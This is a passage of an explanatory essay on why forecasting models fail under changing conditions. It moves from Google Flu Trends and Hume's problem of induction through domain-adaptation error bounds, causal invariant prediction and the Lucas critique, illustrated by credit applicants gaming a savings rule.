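The official figures were therefore very useful when a week old but much less useful after a year. Flu seasons differ in timing and severity, so last January's figure is a poor guide to this January's, and the year-old figure missed the swine flu entirely. Google's model relied on search habits from several past years, but its estimates still responded to each week's searches, which may be why it did better than the year-old figure.

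The CDC revises its figures as late reports come in, so a forecaster at the time would not have had the final numbers. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression that used the same latest figure did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24.

A low average error also makes the rule look more useful than it is. If flu is growing by 30% a week, the rule's prediction is 23% too low every week until the growth slows. Health officials want early warning, but the rule only repeats a report they already have. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2022) introduces a variant that also projects the latest change forward. This variant would overshoot at the peak, but it does better during steady growth. If the share has just risen from 2.0% to 2.6%, it predicts 3.2%, close to the 3.4% that another week of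 30% growth would bring.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the rule's success partly to its simplicity. Castle replies that adaptability matters more, since always predicting the long-run average is also simple and usually works badly. The latest figure already includes the effect of every change so far, even those nobody has identified. Clements and Hendry apply the same reasoning to sudden breaks in economic data.

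Search data were still useful when combined with official figures. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google's estimates to a constantly refitted model based on past flu levels cut the model's error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Kandula and Shaman corrected each Google estimate using the official figures and Google estimates from the preceding weeks. Over four ordinary seasons, the mean squared error was 0.38 for Google's estimates alone, 0.30 for a forecast from official figures alone, and 0.22 for the corrected estimates.

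In 2012–13, the correction would have cut Google's error from 5.75 to 0.62. The forecast from official figures alone had an even lower error, 0.43, so a forecaster would have done better that winter without the search data.

### Hume and Goodman on learning from the past

Even the latest-figure rule assumes that something about the past will continue. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that neither logic nor experience can prove this assumption. Logic alone cannot rule out a change in the course of nature, because such a change involves no contradiction. People with flu, for example, could stop searching for it tomorrow. Arguing from experience that the future will resemble the past because it has so far is circular, since the argument relies on the assumption it is meant to prove. Hume concluded that habit leads people to expect regularities to continue,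 and he did not think they could stop expecting this.

The circularity matters because the opposite assumption can be defended in the same way. A forecaster who always expects past patterns to reverse has a terrible record, but by that assumption a terrible record is a reason to expect success next time.

The same objection applies to testing a model on a later period. Bertrand Russell wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that people have experience of "past futures, but not of future futures". The 42 weeks on which Ginsberg and colleagues tested their model were a past future. The test showed that search habits in 2007 and early 2008 resembled those of earlier years, but any conclusion about 2009 required a further assumption.

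Hans Reichenbach offered a practical reply in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). If an event has a stable long-run frequency, someone who keeps revising an estimate from observed cases will eventually find it, and if it has none, no method will find one. The argument doesn't show how long this will take, and many other ways of revising an estimate would also eventually find the frequency. But it does support updating a model continually over fitting it once and leaving it alone.

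Hume's argument casts equal doubt on every prediction, from tomorrow's sunrise to the output of an equation built from searches about bronchitis, so it gives little help in choosing between models. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) is more useful. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Someone who expects the emeralds examined afterward to be green and someone who expects them to be grue, and therefore blue, both believe that the future will resemble the past, but they disagree about the respect in which it will.

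Google's model faced a less artificial version of this problem. Before 2009, searches for "symptoms of flu" and "symptoms of bronchitis" both closely followed the official figures. During the pandemic, the flu searches still followed them, but the bronchitis searches fell well short. Nobody could have told from the earlier figures alone which pattern would last. D'Amour and colleagues found the same difficulty in models that scored equally on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests.

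Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green". This helps little with a new kind of input, which has no track record. A modeller can at least write down which relationship should last and why. "People with a fever search for fever" is a better reason than "this search had the highest correlation", though confidence in the first reason also comes from past experience.

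### A bound with a term nobody can measure in advance

Most mathematical guarantees for machine learning assume that the environment doesn't change, as Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what can be guaranteed when it does. For a model that makes yes-or-no predictions, they proved that

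error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

with an extra allowance for chance when d comes from samples. The term d measures the distance between the old and new inputs. Take any two models of the type in use and compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest such difference is ½d. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest combined error, on old and new data together, that any single model of that type can achieve.

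The proof takes three steps. Let h be the model in use and h* the model that achieves λ.

1. The error of h on new data is at most the error of h* there plus the share of new cases on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most ½d higher than the share of old cases on which they disagree.
3. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no outcome, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on old cases is at most the sum of their errors there.

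Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if h is wrong on 5% of old cases, ½d is 10% and λ is 4%, then h is wrong on at most 19% of new cases.

The people who maintain a model can estimate the first two terms before any new outcomes arrive. They know its error on old data, and they can estimate the distance, d, by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. But λ depends on the new outcomes. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every outcome reverses. Then d is zero, and a model with a 5% error on old data has a 95% error on new data. Every model's two errors add to 100%, so λ is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case for their theory, which is reasonable when moving a spam filter to a new user. In a crisis, that assumption may fail. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that even a distance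 of zero between old and new inputs may not be enough.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a large value does not mean that a model will fail. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) largely rules out methods that do without λ. The paper considers three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that one model of the chosen type works well on both datasets, and that the chance of the outcome for given inputs stays the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two is missing, the other two can't guarantee that a method will succeed without outcomes from the new data.

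Covariate shift provides so little protection because it restricts only inputs that occur in both datasets. In an extreme example, all the patients in the old dataset have even-numbered ages and survive, while all those in the new one have odd-numbered ages and die. The risk at each age has not changed, because no age occurs in both groups. A model that can only divide patients at a single age cut-off can barely distinguish the two groups by age. Yet a model that fits the old dataset perfectly is wrong about every patient in the new one.

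Real data are rarely this unfavorable, but the theorems also apply to importance weighting, which lenders can use while they wait for defaults. Ben David and colleagues show that this weighting can greatly improve predictions in one situation and badly damage them in another, even though the available data look identical in both. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of that data can be new inputs without outcomes, which are usually cheap to collect.

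### Models built on causes

A modeller who can't assume that every relationship will last might assume only that the relationships between an outcome and its causes will. Cold weather makes people turn on their heating, and should still do so if the calendar or the news changes. Searches are an effect of flu, and how closely they follow it depends on people's habits, the news and the design of the search page. Predicting from causes therefore requires the weaker assumption that the process producing the outcome stays the same while other things change.

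Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). They take data from several settings, such as different hospitals or periods, and look for sets of inputs whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every setting. Under the method's assumptions, inputs that appear in every such set are probably causes.

An invented example shows what a modeller can gain. Measure everything as a difference from its average, and suppose that

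flu now = earlier infections + noise

searches = flu now + noise

Earlier infections and the first noise term each have a variance of 1, so a prediction from earlier infections has a mean squared error of 1. If the noise in searches has a variance of 0.5, the best prediction from searches is 0.8 times their level, with an error of 0.4. If news coverage then makes searches more erratic and raises the variance of their noise to 8, the error of that same prediction increases to 5.2, while the error of the prediction from earlier infections stays at 1.

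In the same example, if the variance only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the search-based prediction has an error of 0.72 and is still better. It becomes worse only once the variance has nearly tripled. A modeller who leaves out non-causal inputs therefore gives up some accuracy when those inputs change little, in exchange for protection against large changes. Nastl and Hardt compared the two approaches on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). In every task, models that used all the available inputs were more accurate in new settings than models restricted to likely causes. The shifts in those tasks may have been too mild for the restriction to help.

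Causal relationships can change too. Age and kidney function are plausible causes of death after heart surgery, but the risk for patients with the same EuroSCORE inputs roughly halved in ten years. A fully causal model would have had to include the quality of anaesthesia and aftercare, which EuroSCORE did not record.

Finding stable relationships also requires data in which the unstable ones have already varied. Ginsberg and colleagues in effect ran a rough test for stability by favouring searches that worked in all nine regions, and the bronchitis searches passed. But the regions had been through the same winters and used the same search engine, so agreement between them was not evidence of whether the searches would work in a spring pandemic.

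Some methods for neural networks instead seek stability by transforming the inputs until the old and new cases look alike, without considering cause and effect. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the transformed inputs match and the error on old data is small, but the model still fails on new data because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome differs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that forcing the inputs to match is often too strict. For example, if a hospital's patients have become older, matching the two groups may discard information about age. The matching may be unnecessary if the training data already included enough old people.

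### When people respond to a policy

Relationships can also stop holding because someone acts on them. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that people base their decisions partly on what they expect a government to do, so a change of policy can alter the relationships that economists used to predict its effects.

Inflation and unemployment are a standard example. Suppose that

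unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

and that people have always expected inflation of 2%. In past data, inflation of 6% goes with unemployment of 3%, so a government might aim for 6% inflation to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect 6%, they build it into wages and prices. Unemployment returns to 5%, and the country is left with higher inflation.

Borrowers can react to a credit score in the same way. Imagine that 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have at least £1,000 in savings, and that 2% of them default, compared with 6% of the others. The lender starts to favour applicants with savings. Applicants learn of this, and 200 of the others borrow £1,000 from relatives for the day of the application. The group with apparent savings now has 400 members, and its default rate has doubled to 4%, although no individual has become more likely to default. The lender's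 old data contained no sign of this problem because nobody had a reason to borrow savings before the rule existed.

Lucas wanted economists to model the things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. This is similar to the argument for causal models and has the same weakness, because preferences and technology may also change. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995) and found little evidence that the problem Lucas described had undermined economists' equations. Some policy changes may be too small for people to notice, or may give them too little reason to act differently.

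A lender can look for such reactions by applying a new rule to a random tenth of its applicants and comparing their defaults with everyone else's. The trial gives the lender data on outcomes under the new rule, which old records don't contain. It could still miss the reactions if applicants take longer than the trial to work out what the rule rewards.
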